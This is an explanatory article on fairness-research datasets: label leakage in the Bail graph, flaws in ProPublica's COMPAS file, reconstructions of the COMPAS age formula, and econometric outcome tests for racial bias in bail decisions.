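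The comparison isn't perfect, because Qian and colleagues also included the incomplete records, which might be easier to predict if, for example, they contain more people who never returned. But the other scores that Qian and colleagues report imply that giving everyone the same label would have been right at most about 72 percent of the time, which is still 16 points below their result. Leakage through TIME seems the most likely explanation for most of the difference.

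Agarwal and colleagues report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the event than to a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect ranking gives 100 percent. On the Bail graph, their networks scored between 79.7 and 92.4 percent, depending on the type of network and whether it used NIFTY.

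If TIME nearly reveals the answer, the networks may have fallen well short of 100 because of the occasional coding in the last row of the invented example. Suppose that one in ten people who never returned had the follow-up length in TIME, and the rest had zero. A model that ranked people only by TIME would put that tenth above nearly everyone who did return, and would have an AUROC of about 90 percent. To do better, it would have to learn that both very low and very high values mean "no return". Graph networks also mix each person's data with that of their neighbors, which would weaken the signal from TIME. These explanations are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested them.

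A researcher could easily test this by deleting TIME, retraining the same models and checking whether accuracy falls to around 65 percent. The researcher should also delete FILE, since it only records how Schmidt and Witte divided their data.

Leakage would also distort the fairness results. A model that can infer most people's outcomes from TIME makes few mistakes about either racial group, so the equal opportunity difference tends to shrink. The statistical parity difference moves toward the actual difference between the groups' rates of return to prison. Neither number would measure how fair the model would be when predicting future outcomes.

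### How the edges were made

The edges don't represent friendships, family ties or shared arrests. Agarwal and colleagues started with an ordinary table and linked people whose rows looked similar. Their appendix describes a similarity score based on the Minkowski distance, a family of measures that includes ordinary straight-line distance:

similarity(u, v) = 1 / (1 + distance(u, v)).

Two identical people have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1. Two people at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues connected a pair if its similarity was at least 60 percent of the maximum. If the maximum is 1, the cutoff is 0.6, and any two people less than about 0.67 apart get an edge.

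This makes the graph very sensitive to how the columns are scaled. If age stayed in months, two otherwise identical people born a month apart would be at a distance of 1 and get no edge, but that difference would hardly matter if the columns were first put on a common scale. Agarwal and colleagues don't state in the appendix which scaling they used.

The problems in the table carry over into the graph. Two people with incomplete records share the same meaningless zeros for alcohol and drugs, so they may look more alike than they were. If TIME was among the columns compared, people who never returned to prison would also tend to be linked to each other, because most of them have a zero in that column.

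Agarwal and colleagues count 321,308 edges, while Qian and colleagues count 311,870. The difference is 9,438, exactly half the number of people. Counts for the two credit datasets that Agarwal and colleagues released alongside this one also differ by half the number of people, by 500 for 1,000 people and by 15,000 for 30,000. These differences would arise if the larger counts included a link from each person to themselves and treated each such link as half an edge. The graph is probably the same in both papers, and the average person has about 33 neighbors, not counting themselves.

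### Does the graph help?

The edges come from columns the model already has, so they may add no new information. Qian and colleagues tested this by comparing graph networks with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard neural network that uses only each person's own row. The graph networks were the basic GCN and two methods designed for fairness, FairGNN and NIFTY. The last two columns of the table show the gaps between racial groups in percentage points.

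| Method | Uses the graph? | Accuracy | AUROC | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No | 88.1% | 90.7% | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| GCN | Yes | 84.5% | 88.8% | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| FairGNN | Yes | 84.5% | 89.1% | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| NIFTY | Yes | 77.7% | 81.3% | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The MLP had the highest accuracy and by far the smallest statistical parity difference. All four models had nearly the same equal opportunity difference. Compared with GCN, NIFTY reduced the statistical parity difference by about 2 points but lost about 7 points of accuracy. The MLP, which ignores the graph, reduced it by almost 7 points and raised accuracy by almost 4. On this dataset, much of the unfairness that graph methods try to remove seems to come from using the graph.

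Qian and colleagues explain that edges based on similarity only repeat information already in the features, and may add noise. They found broadly the same thing on the two credit datasets, although GCN did slightly better than the MLP on some prediction measures in the smaller one. Their results don't depend on where the Bail records come from. But if TIME is among the features, the MLP has a particular advantage on Bail, because it uses each person's own value without mixing in anyone else's.

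Qian and colleagues also found a problem with the original comparison between NIFTY and FairGNN: Agarwal and colleagues used a different rule for each method to choose which version of the neural network to test, out of those produced during training. On the German credit data, changing only this rule moved NIFTY's statistical parity difference from 2.6 to 8.2 points. Qian and colleagues used the same rule for every method in their own tests. They considered only versions whose scores on held-out data were within 5 to 10 percent of the best, and picked the one with the smallest combined gap between groups.

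## How ProPublica built the COMPAS file

The origin of the COMPAS file, unlike that of the Bail graph, is well documented. ProPublica journalists Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu, Lauren Kirchner and Julia Angwin assembled it in 2016 and described most of their steps in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The file still contains a serious error, which raised the share of people with a new arrest from about 36 to 45 percent. Nobody seems to have pointed it out in print until 2019.

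### Matching scores to outcomes

ProPublica chose Broward County because it was large and used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. In response to a public records request, the sheriff's office sent the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed at the pretrial stage and discarded those assessed for parole, probation or other purposes. Northpointe later questioned whether the remaining people were awaiting trial. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the county's data include each person's legal status at the time of scoring.

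The scores came without outcomes, so ProPublica had to collect those separately. It downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website. It also got jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections. It then matched these records to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth.

The scores didn't come with case numbers either, so ProPublica assumed that a score belonged to a case if the arrest or charge date fell within 30 days of the COMPAS screening. Any offense the person committed after that case could count as recidivism.

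Northpointe defined recidivism in its own research as an arrest with fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. ProPublica interpreted this as a new criminal offense that led to a jail booking. It excluded traffic tickets, some violations of local ordinances, arrests for failing to appear in court, and later charges for crimes committed before the screening. ProPublica took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as predicting a new misdemeanor or felony within two years. The outcome therefore measures recorded arrests or charges rather than crimes committed.

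Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* notes that the charges used to measure recidivism come only from Broward County. Someone who moved to Miami and was arrested there would appear in the data as not having reoffended.

### From 18,610 people to 6,172

ProPublica's account does not mention some of the filters. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, worked out the unmentioned ones by comparing the published files.

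| Who remains | People | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored in 2013–14 | 18,610 | |
| People scored at the pretrial stage | 11,757 | 6,853 |
| People with ID numbers up to 11001 | 11,001 | 756 |
| People with a criminal case that ProPublica could find | 10,331 | 670 |
| People in the two-year file | 7,214 | 3,117 |
| People whose arrest was within 30 days of screening | 6,172 | 1,042 |

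The third row covers the last 756 ID numbers, which ProPublica dropped for no reason that Barenstein could find. The numbers aren't in date order, so many of the people dropped had been screened early enough to have two full years of records.

ProPublica used the 7,214-row file to compare error rates and a 6,172-row subset for a regression that needed details of each person's case. Most later papers use the subset. The software toolkit Responsibly reproduces it, and the toolkit's *Demo* repeats ProPublica's reasons for each exclusion. To be kept, a row needed a case within 30 days, a known recidivism status, a charge more serious than an ordinary traffic offense, and a valid score. The 7,214-row file already excluded people with no case or no score, and only two people had traffic charges, so nearly all of the 1,042 people removed must have failed the 30-day condition.

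The 6,172 people include 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. About four in five are men.

### The main columns

The file has about 50 columns, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). These are the ones that matter most for fairness research.

| Column | Meaning |
|---|---|
| decile_score | COMPAS score for general recidivism, from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 |
| score_text | Band for that score: low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10) |
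| v_decile_score, v_score_text | The same for violent recidivism |
| race | The sheriff's office's category |
| age | Age in April 2016, when ProPublica collected the data |
| priors_count | Number of prior offenses |
| c_charge_degree | Whether the charge that led to the screening was a felony or a misdemeanor |
| days_b_screening_arrest | Days between the arrest and the screening |
| is_recid | 1 for a new offense at any time before the records end, −1 if ProPublica found no case |
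| two_year_recid | 1 for a new offense within two years of the screening |

COMPAS calculates a raw score, then converts it to a decile by ranking it against the scores of a reference population, so a decile score of 8 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of a new arrest. Northpointe objected that the county might have used different reference populations for different people, in which case the same decile could represent different raw scores. ProPublica replied only that it had used the bands Northpointe's software assigned.

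The three bands are Northpointe's, although *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) attributes them to ProPublica. ProPublica merged medium and high into a single "higher risk" group because Northpointe's guide says supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones. The 7,214-row file has 1,914 people in the medium band and 1,403 in the high band, so someone described as "high risk" in a paper using this data is more likely than not to have a medium COMPAS score.

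The race column has the values Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Because Hispanic is one of these values, nobody in the COMPAS file can be recorded as both Black and Hispanic. SCPS records Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. Criminal Justice Datasheets could not establish whether defendants described their own race or an officer described it for them.

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* finds at least one missing value in 6,395 of the file's 7,214 rows, so a researcher who drops every incomplete row keeps only 819. Many of the blanks probably mean that something didn't happen. For example, a person with no new offense has no date for one.

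### The missing cutoff

ProPublica wrote that it had removed people with less than two years of recidivism information. The records end on April 1, 2016, so this rule should have removed everyone screened after April 1, 2014. Barenstein plotted the screening dates and found 998 people in the two-year file who were screened after that date, all of whom had a new arrest.

The cause is the rule ProPublica used to build the file, which kept people who had either a new offense within two years or at least two years outside jail and prison. People who entered the data too late to have two years of follow-up were therefore kept if they reoffended and dropped if they did not. The following example uses four invented people to show this.

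| Screened | New arrest | Months of records by April 1, 2016 | ProPublica's rule | Same cutoff for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2013 | None | 34 | Keep | Keep |
| June 1, 2013 | January 2014 | 34 | Keep | Keep |
| October 1, 2014 | None | 18 | Drop | Drop |
| October 1, 2014 | March 2015 | 18 | Keep | Drop |

Two of these four people have a new arrest. With the same cutoff for everyone, the file has one recidivist out of two people, or 50 percent. Under ProPublica's rule, it has two out of three, or 67 percent, because the rule drops the third person, who has no new arrest but hasn't yet been followed for two years, and keeps the fourth, who was rearrested before the two years were over.

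In ProPublica's file, 3,251 of 7,214 people (45.1 percent) have a new offense within two years. Removing the 998 people leaves 2,253 of 6,216 (36.2 percent). Barenstein checked this with a survival analysis, which needs no cutoff because it uses each person's records for as long as they last. The analysis estimated a two-year rate of 34 percent in the larger set of 10,331 people.

The 30-day filter doesn't fix the problem. Among the 6,172 people in the smaller set, 2,809 have a new offense, which is 45.5 percent.

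The effect varies across the fairness measures. The table below uses Barenstein's counts and treats medium and high scores as "high risk", as ProPublica did. Each gap is the figure for Black defendants minus the figure for white defendants, in percentage points.

| Measure | Everyone, original | Everyone, corrected | Gap, original | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% | 12.1 | 12.6 |
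| Positive predictive value | 61.4% | 52.4% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Event rate among people labelled low risk | 31.2% | 23.9% | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% | −19.7 | −20.9 |
| Share labelled high risk | 46.0% | 43.3% | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% | −3.2 | −6.5 |

The correction can't change the false positive rate, because that rate is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate could have changed, but 62 percent of the extra recidivists were labelled high risk, close to the 63 percent among the others. ProPublica's main finding, that the two kinds of error fell differently on Black and white defendants, therefore still holds.

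Correcting the data changes the measures calculated among people with a given score, which Northpointe relied on to defend COMPAS. In the corrected data, a person labelled high risk has only about an even chance of a new arrest. Overall accuracy hardly changes, as Barenstein notes, but the gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants doubles.

The error matters more for someone who trains a new model on the file, because the model will learn the inflated rate and overestimate people's risk. If its inputs include the screening date, it can also learn that everyone screened after April 1, 2014 has a new arrest, which gives it the right answer for 14 percent of the file. This is label leakage, as with the TIME column in the North Carolina data.

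One line of code fixes this by dropping everyone screened after the cutoff. An earlier cutoff might be better, because people who spent early 2014 in jail also had less than two years of freedom before the data ends. But Barenstein found that moving it to January 15 changes the rate only to 36.3 percent. Researchers have to apply the fix themselves because, according to Criminal Justice Datasheets, ProPublica hasn't updated the data since 2017.

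The mistake lasted because ProPublica published its raw data and the code for its statistical analysis, but not the code that turned the raw data into the finished file. Northpointe, its critics and its defenders worked from that file.

The separate file for violent recidivism has the same flaw, and it also leaves out people whose new offense was nonviolent, when it should count them as having no violent offense. This omission makes violent recidivism look more common than it was. ProPublica used a different, larger set of 6,454 people for its own table of errors in predicting violent recidivism.

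### Other faults in the records

Matching by name and birthday sometimes joined one person's score to someone else's criminal record. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75 percent, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. At that rate, around 270 people in the 7,214-row file have the wrong history or outcome, though the number could be from about 140 to 400.

The age column is also wrong for prediction. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, but the screenings took place between January 2013 and December 2014, so everyone appears one to three years older than when they were scored. Someone screened at 23 can fall outside the "under 25" group that ProPublica used in its regression. Age is one of the strongest predictors of a new arrest, so researchers should recalculate age at screening from the date of birth.

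The data also appear to be missing some charges. About 69 percent of people took the COMPAS survey on the day they entered jail or the day after, so almost every screening should have a charge close to it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, rebuilt the data from the raw records and found screenings with no charge near them. The 30-day rule removes these people from the data but doesn't recover the charges. Prior offenses and new offenses may be missing as well, and no filter on the screening date will detect those gaps. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) also started from the raw records, added probation histories, and had only 1,954 usable records left.

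Barenstein lists several smaller oddities. Very few people have screening dates in June and July 2013, a gap already present in the county's data. It isn't clear how ProPublica chose between screenings for the 688 people who had more than one. For 63 people, the recorded time outside prison is negative.

### What the file lacks

Nobody can recalculate a COMPAS score from this file, because it has none of the answers to the full 137-item questionnaire. Northpointe, now called equivant, objects to that number in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. But the file also lacks many of the items that do count. Rudin and colleagues added probation data from the county clerk, then checked how many inputs to each part of the score they could work out from public records.

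| Part of the score | Inputs available | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General score |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violent score |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violent score |
| Work and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General score |

Apart from age, the public records supply 4 of the 26 inputs to the general score, the one most papers use. The missing inputs include how hard the person finds it to get a job above minimum wage. The file includes the current charge, but according to Rudin and colleagues, neither COMPAS score uses it.

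This limits what researchers can learn about the score from the file. Two people with the same age and record may have different scores because they gave different answers about work or drugs, which only Northpointe and the county can see.

### Rebuilding the score from its lower edge

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the formula anyway. Northpointe's guide presents the violent score as a weighted sum, in which age and age at first arrest lower the score and everything else raises it. Rudin and colleagues understood the general score to work the same way. If so, the lowest score at each age should belong to someone with no criminal history, a first arrest at their current age, and the least risky answers to every other question. That person's score should depend only on age, so plotting the lowest raw score at each age should show how the formula treats age.

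If the guide were right, the edge would be a straight line. It is a curve, and it is steepest for the young. For the general score, Rudin and colleagues approximated it with three lines:

- up to about age 33: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from about 33 to 50: −0.033 × age − 0.961
- from about 50: −0.021 × age − 1.534

Aging from 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by 0.56, while aging from 50 to 60 lowers it by only 0.21. The estimate relies on about 100 people with the lowest scores for their age, and outsiders cannot check their answers to the missing questions. But at many ages several people had exactly the same lowest score, as one would expect if age alone had produced it.

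The curve matters for interpreting ProPublica's regression, in which Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar records, ages and later outcomes. ProPublica sorted age into three broad groups. Black defendants in Broward were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so grouping age this broadly can make part of its effect look like an effect of race.

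Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and used several machine-learning methods to predict what was left. Adding race to the criminal history inputs reduced the typical error by only 2 to 3 percent. They concluded that, after accounting for age and criminal history, COMPAS depends at most weakly on race.

The finding about age is stronger than the one about race, because a small improvement in prediction is compatible with a modest but consistent difference between groups. Criminal history also explained surprisingly little of the remaining score, so much of it probably comes from the missing questions about work and drugs, whose answers may differ by race. When Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on their own version of the data, with the same three age groups, the effect of race was still large. They showed that ProPublica's method can't determine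 whether COMPAS scores depend on race, but the public data can't rule that out.

Rudin and colleagues also found people whose scores looked far too low. One man had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery and battery on a police officer, and the lowest possible score for violence. Questionnaire answers missing from the file could explain a high score for someone with no record, but a low score for someone with a long record is harder to explain, because only age and age at first arrest are supposed to reduce the score. They suspect that someone typed in the wrong inputs or left them out. ProPublica's name matching could also be the cause, if it attached one person's record to another person's low score.

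Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe. Rudin and colleagues quote and answer them in a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza called the formula in the guide "clearly informal" and said the guide was no place to discuss how the model transforms its variables. They didn't say that age enters the model linearly, and Rudin and colleagues took the reply as a sign that it doesn't.

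Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the lower edge of the scores became somewhat clearer when plotted against criminal history, so their data may partly explain the weak link they had first reported. They still couldn't recover the rest of the formula without the answers about work and drugs. Northpointe also replied that every agency using COMPAS can see all the variables and the scoring process. Defendants and researchers who download the file don't have that access.

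## Studies of racial disparity in judges' bail decisions

Rudin and colleagues could not settle whether race affects COMPAS scores because they lacked the questionnaire answers. Researchers who study bail judges have a similar problem because they can see whom a judge released, but not everything the judge knew about the person.

Researchers use "racial disparity" in bail decisions to mean three different quantities. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) reports all three for 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. In these cases, 76.7 percent of white defendants and 69.5 percent of Black defendants were released before trial, a raw gap of 7.2 percentage points. Among defendants with similar charges and records who came before the same court at about the same time, the gap was 5.2 points. Arnold and colleagues attribute about 4.2 points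 to discrimination, which they define as releasing white and Black defendants at different rates when they are equally likely to miss court or have a new arrest.

The racial gap in bail decisions that remains after controls is a poor measure of discrimination because it can be too large or too small. It can be too large if judges consider a relevant factor missing from the data, such as the strength of the evidence, and that factor differs between the groups. Economists call this omitted variable bias.

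The opposite error, included variable bias, comes from controlling for too much. Suppose two groups of 100 people are equally likely to miss court, but police have previously arrested 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second because they patrol the second group's neighborhoods more heavily. A judge who jails everyone with a prior arrest jails 20 more people from the second group. A regression that controls for prior arrests shows no gap, because the judge treats people with the same record the same way.

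Whether that judge discriminates depends on the definition. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which requires intent, from disparate impact, which concerns a rule's effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone, but it excluded many Black workers and had little to do with job performance. Arnold and colleagues apply the idea of disparate impact to bail, where the legitimate goal is to prevent missed court dates and new crimes.

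### Regressions on the federal survey

Most of the older national evidence comes from regressions on SCPS, the federal sample of felony defendants in large counties. The Prison Policy Initiative (2019) summarizes studies by Stephen Demuth, Traci Schlesinger, Frank McIntyre and Shima Baradaran, and Lisa Stolzenberg and colleagues.

| Study | SCPS years | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Demuth (2003) | 1990–1996 | 67% of white, 55% of Black and 50% of Hispanic defendants released |
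| Schlesinger (2005) | 1990–2000 | Odds of pretrial detention 25% higher for Black defendants |
| McIntyre and Baradaran (2012) | 1990–2006 | 41.6% of Black and 34.4% of white defendants held; no good evidence of bias after accounting for predicted misconduct |
| Stolzenberg and colleagues (2013) | 1990–2004 | Little evidence of a strong race effect on decisions before trial |

Schlesinger's figure is a difference in odds, the chance of detention divided by the chance of release, so the gap in detention rates is smaller than it may sound. If 34 percent of white defendants stay in jail and the odds for comparable Black defendants are 25 percent higher, about 39 percent of those Black defendants stay in jail, a gap of 5 points. Demuth's study is often summarized as finding that Black defendants were "66 percent more likely" to be detained, which is probably also a difference in odds. Based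 on his release rates, 45 percent of Black defendants and 33 percent of white defendants stayed in jail, so the chance of detention was only about 36 percent higher for Black defendants.

Money accounts for part of the gap. Demuth found that when a judge set bail, 54 percent of white defendants got out, compared with 40 percent of Black and 28 percent of Hispanic defendants. Shawn Bushway and Jonah Gelbach studied felony cases from 2000 and 2002 in five large counties, including Broward. They found that bail was about $7,000 higher for Black defendants than for white defendants in violent cases and $13,000 higher in drug cases.

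Latino defendants often fared worst. Schlesinger found that whenever judges treated Black and Latino defendants with similar legal characteristics differently, the Latino defendants got the less favorable decision. Levin designed a study of the 1990–2004 data to test whether Latino defendants were less likely to be released than others, and whether any gap was larger in counties with fast-growing Latino populations. His county statistics include jail capacity, the crime rate and the method of choosing judges. The archive's description of the study doesn't include results.

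McIntyre and Baradaran's findings on racial disparity in detention depended heavily on their choice of controls. The raw gap was about 7 percentage points, and it grew to 9 when they compared defendants in the same county and period with a similar predicted chance of flight or rearrest. But they concluded that there was no good evidence of bias after accounting for future misconduct, especially violent crime. That conclusion relies on predictions from recorded arrests, so label bias in the arrest data could exaggerate Black defendants' risk and make discrimination by judges look justified.

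These studies cover heavily overlapping years, so they are not independent. Racial disparities also vary widely by county, which a national average does not show. In a 2019 policy paper, Dobbie and Yang compared similar defendants within each of the 39 counties in the 2009 wave. Black defendants were more likely than similar white defendants to be detained in 23 counties and less likely in 14, with no gap in two. They were 34 percent more likely to be detained in Harris County, Texas, and 1 percent less likely in Baltimore County, Maryland.

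### The last person released

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed a way to look for bias without knowing everything the decision-maker knew. Applied to bail, his outcome test assumes that a judge releases people whose risk of misconduct is below some limit. The riskiest defendants released in each group, called marginal defendants, are right at that limit. If the judge uses the same limit for everyone, marginal white and marginal Black defendants should commit misconduct equally often. If marginal white defendants do so more often, the judge has accepted more risk from white defendants.

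Marginal defendants are hard to identify. Researchers can easily calculate the misconduct rate of everyone released, but this average also depends on how many low-risk people each group contains. Economists call this the infra-marginality problem. The following example uses two invented groups of 100 people.

| Chance of misconduct if released | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
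| 10% | 50 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 30 |
| 30% | 10 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 30 |

A fair judge releases everyone with a risk of 30 percent or less. A biased judge does the same for group A but releases members of group B only if their risk is 20 percent or less.

| | Released | Average misconduct rate | Rate for the last people released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either judge | 80 | 15% | 30% |
| Group B, fair judge | 70 | 20% | 30% |
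| Group B, biased judge | 50 | 16% | 20% |

The averages are misleading for both judges, and only the last column correctly shows whether each judge is biased. Under the fair judge, released members of group B misbehave more often, as if the judge had been too lenient with them. Under the biased judge, the averages are almost equal, as if there were no bias.

Williams and Kolter (2021), in *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions*, compare two scenarios. In both, the judge sets cash bail for 55 percent of one group and 35 percent of the other, and the people given bail have the same average chances of missing court. But the judge applies one risk threshold to everyone in the first scenario and a stricter threshold to one group in the second, so one cannot tell from these figures whether the judge holds the groups to different standards. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem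 of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, describe the same problem in tests for discrimination in lending, hiring and policing.

### Miami and Philadelphia

*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) estimated misconduct among marginal defendants, using 162,836 cases from Philadelphia and 93,417 weekend cases from Miami-Dade. Judges in both courts take turns on bail duty, so the judge a defendant gets depends mostly on the time of arrest. A strict judge and a lenient one in the same court therefore see similar defendants, and any difference in later arrests should come from the additional people the lenient judge releases.

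Suppose, for example, that two judges each see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants.

| | Strict judge: released | New arrests | Lenient judge: released | New arrests | Rate among the extra 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 600 | 100 | 700 | 120 | 20% |
| Black defendants | 600 | 130 | 700 | 140 | 10% |

Released Black defendants have more new arrests on average under both judges. But the 100 additional white defendants have 20 new arrests, compared with 10 for the 100 additional Black defendants, which suggests a stricter limit for Black defendants. In general, the calculation is

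marginal misconduct rate = (difference in new arrests) ÷ (difference in releases).

The comparison between lenient and strict judges requires that the lenient judge release everyone the strict judge would, plus some others, and that the judge affect new arrests only through the decision to release. For each defendant, Arnold and colleagues estimated the judge's leniency from that judge's other cases, so that the defendant's own outcome could not affect the measure.

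They estimated that 23.6 percent of marginal white defendants had a new arrest before their case ended, compared with 1.4 percent of marginal Black defendants. The gap of 22.2 points is large, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 42 points. In a simple regression on everyone released, the rate of new arrests was instead 0.7 points higher for Black defendants, which would suggest a small bias against white defendants.

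The result also depends heavily on Miami. In *Online Appendix*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) report a gap of 26.3 points in Miami and 4.5 points in Philadelphia, where the margin of error is about 36 points either way. The Philadelphia data are therefore compatible with severe bias against Black defendants, no bias, or bias against white defendants. They cover only seven bail judges, compared with 170 in Miami.

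Williams and Kolter used a different approach on later records from Philadelphia and Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. They modeled each judge as weighing the harm of a missed court date against the harm of setting bail that a defendant can't pay, then estimated how heavily the judge weighed each harm, separately by race. Nearly all of the 50 busiest judges were more willing to set cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same estimated chance of missing court. This result assumes that the model correctly describes both the judges and the defendants' risks, but it doesn't require random assignment.

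Arnold, Dobbie and Yang suggest that inaccurate stereotypes explain the bias better than hostility. Both white and Black judges showed the bias, and it was larger among inexperienced and part-time judges, who may rely more on quick impressions. Black defendants were also overrepresented among the people with the highest predicted risk, especially for violent crime, so a judge who pictures an extreme case could overestimate the risk of an ordinary Black defendant. This evidence is only suggestive, because experienced judges may differ from inexperienced ones in other ways.

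### The objection and the reply

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that the test can fail even with perfect data. In the model that Arnold, Dobbie and Yang originally used, a judge releases a defendant if

expected misconduct ≤ the judge's perceived benefit of release.

The expected cost and the benefit of releasing a defendant can both depend on race and on other characteristics. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang defined a racially biased judge as one who sees a greater benefit in releasing a white defendant than a Black defendant who is otherwise the same. But the marginal white and Black defendants may differ in more than race.

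Suppose a judge ignores race and releases defendants with jobs, which they would lose in jail, if their risk of misconduct is at most 30 percent, and defendants without jobs if it is at most 10 percent. If three-quarters of marginal white defendants have jobs, their misconduct rate is 25 percent. If only a quarter of marginal Black defendants have jobs, their misconduct rate is 15 percent. The outcome test finds a 10-point gap, although the judge would make the same decision about a white and a Black defendant with the same job status and risk.

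Canay and colleagues show that the test can also miss real bias or find bias against the wrong group. Better data on who was marginal would not fix this. One solution is to assume that race is unrelated to misconduct once the judge's other information is taken into account, which they consider unlikely. The other is to assume that the benefit a judge sees in releasing someone depends only on the person's race, which rules out judges giving extra weight to a job, a disability or a defendant's manner in court.

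If judges release people in order of risk, as the second assumption holds, the misconduct rate of the marginal defendant should rise as judges become more lenient. According to Canay and colleagues, the estimates from Miami and Philadelphia don't appear to follow this pattern. The low new-arrest rate for marginal Black defendants points to the same problem. It was 1.4 percent, compared with close to 19 percent for all released Black defendants, but the last people released should be riskier than average. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang had noticed this gap and took it as evidence that judges badly misjudge the risk of Black defendants.

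They replied to the objection in 2020 by correcting their definition of bias. Under the corrected definition, a judge is biased if the limit for the marginal white defendant is higher than the limit for the marginal Black defendant, whether or not the two are otherwise alike. They wrote that they had always meant a biased judge to be one whose decisions can't be fully explained by accurate predictions of risk. The judge who favors people with jobs therefore counts as racially biased, because that judge holds Black defendants to a stricter limit on average for reasons unrelated to misconduct.

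Hull (2021) defends a similar interpretation in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*. A gap between marginal defendants of different races can rule out that the judge simply ranks people by an accurate prediction of misconduct. But the gap could come from mistaken beliefs or other systematic errors rather than racial preference, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains in its summary of the paper.

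The correction makes the test logically sound but weakens the original conclusion. The Miami result is evidence that Black defendants faced a stricter limit at the margin. It doesn't show that a Miami judge would have treated two defendants differently if they had differed only in race.

### New York City

The New York study avoids part of this dispute because its main estimate doesn't depend on a theory of how judges decide. Instead of comparing marginal defendants, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull ask how often judges release white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. They use two comparisons: one among people who would miss court or have a new arrest, and one among people who would do neither. Their measure of disparate impact is

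Δ = (1 − μ) × Δ₀ + μ × Δ₁.

Here Δ₀ is the white release rate minus the Black release rate among people who would do neither, Δ₁ is the same gap among people who would do at least one, and μ is the share of all defendants who would do at least one.

Nobody knows how the defendants held in jail would have behaved if released. But New York rotates its judges, so all judges in a given court and period see similar defendants. Arnold and colleagues plotted the share of defendants each of the 268 judges released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, which gave an estimated misconduct rate for all defendants, including those held in jail. The estimate was 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants.

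These two numbers allow a rough citywide calculation. Of all white defendants, 20.4 percent were released and then missed court or were arrested again. Dividing this by 34.6 percent, the share who would misbehave in these ways if released, gives a release rate of 59 percent for white defendants who would misbehave. The other rates can be calculated the same way.

| | White | Black | Gap in points |
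|---|---|---|---|
| Released, all defendants | 76.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| Released, of those who would do neither | 86.1% | 82.3% | 3.8 |
| Released, of those who would miss court or have a new arrest | 59.0% | 53.0% | 6.0 |

The weighted average of the last two gaps is about 4.7 points. Arnold and colleagues did the calculation judge by judge, adjusted for the court and time of each hearing, and got 4.2 points out of an adjusted gap of 6.8. They therefore attribute 62 percent of the gap to disparate impact and the rest to differences in risk. Two other ways of extending the trend give a disparate impact share of 79 percent.

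If detention counts as a "high risk" label, the second row of the table shows the judges' false positive rate, a common fairness measure. It was 13.9 percent for white defendants and 17.7 percent for Black defendants. Researchers usually calculate this rate for algorithms, and only for people whose outcomes they can see.

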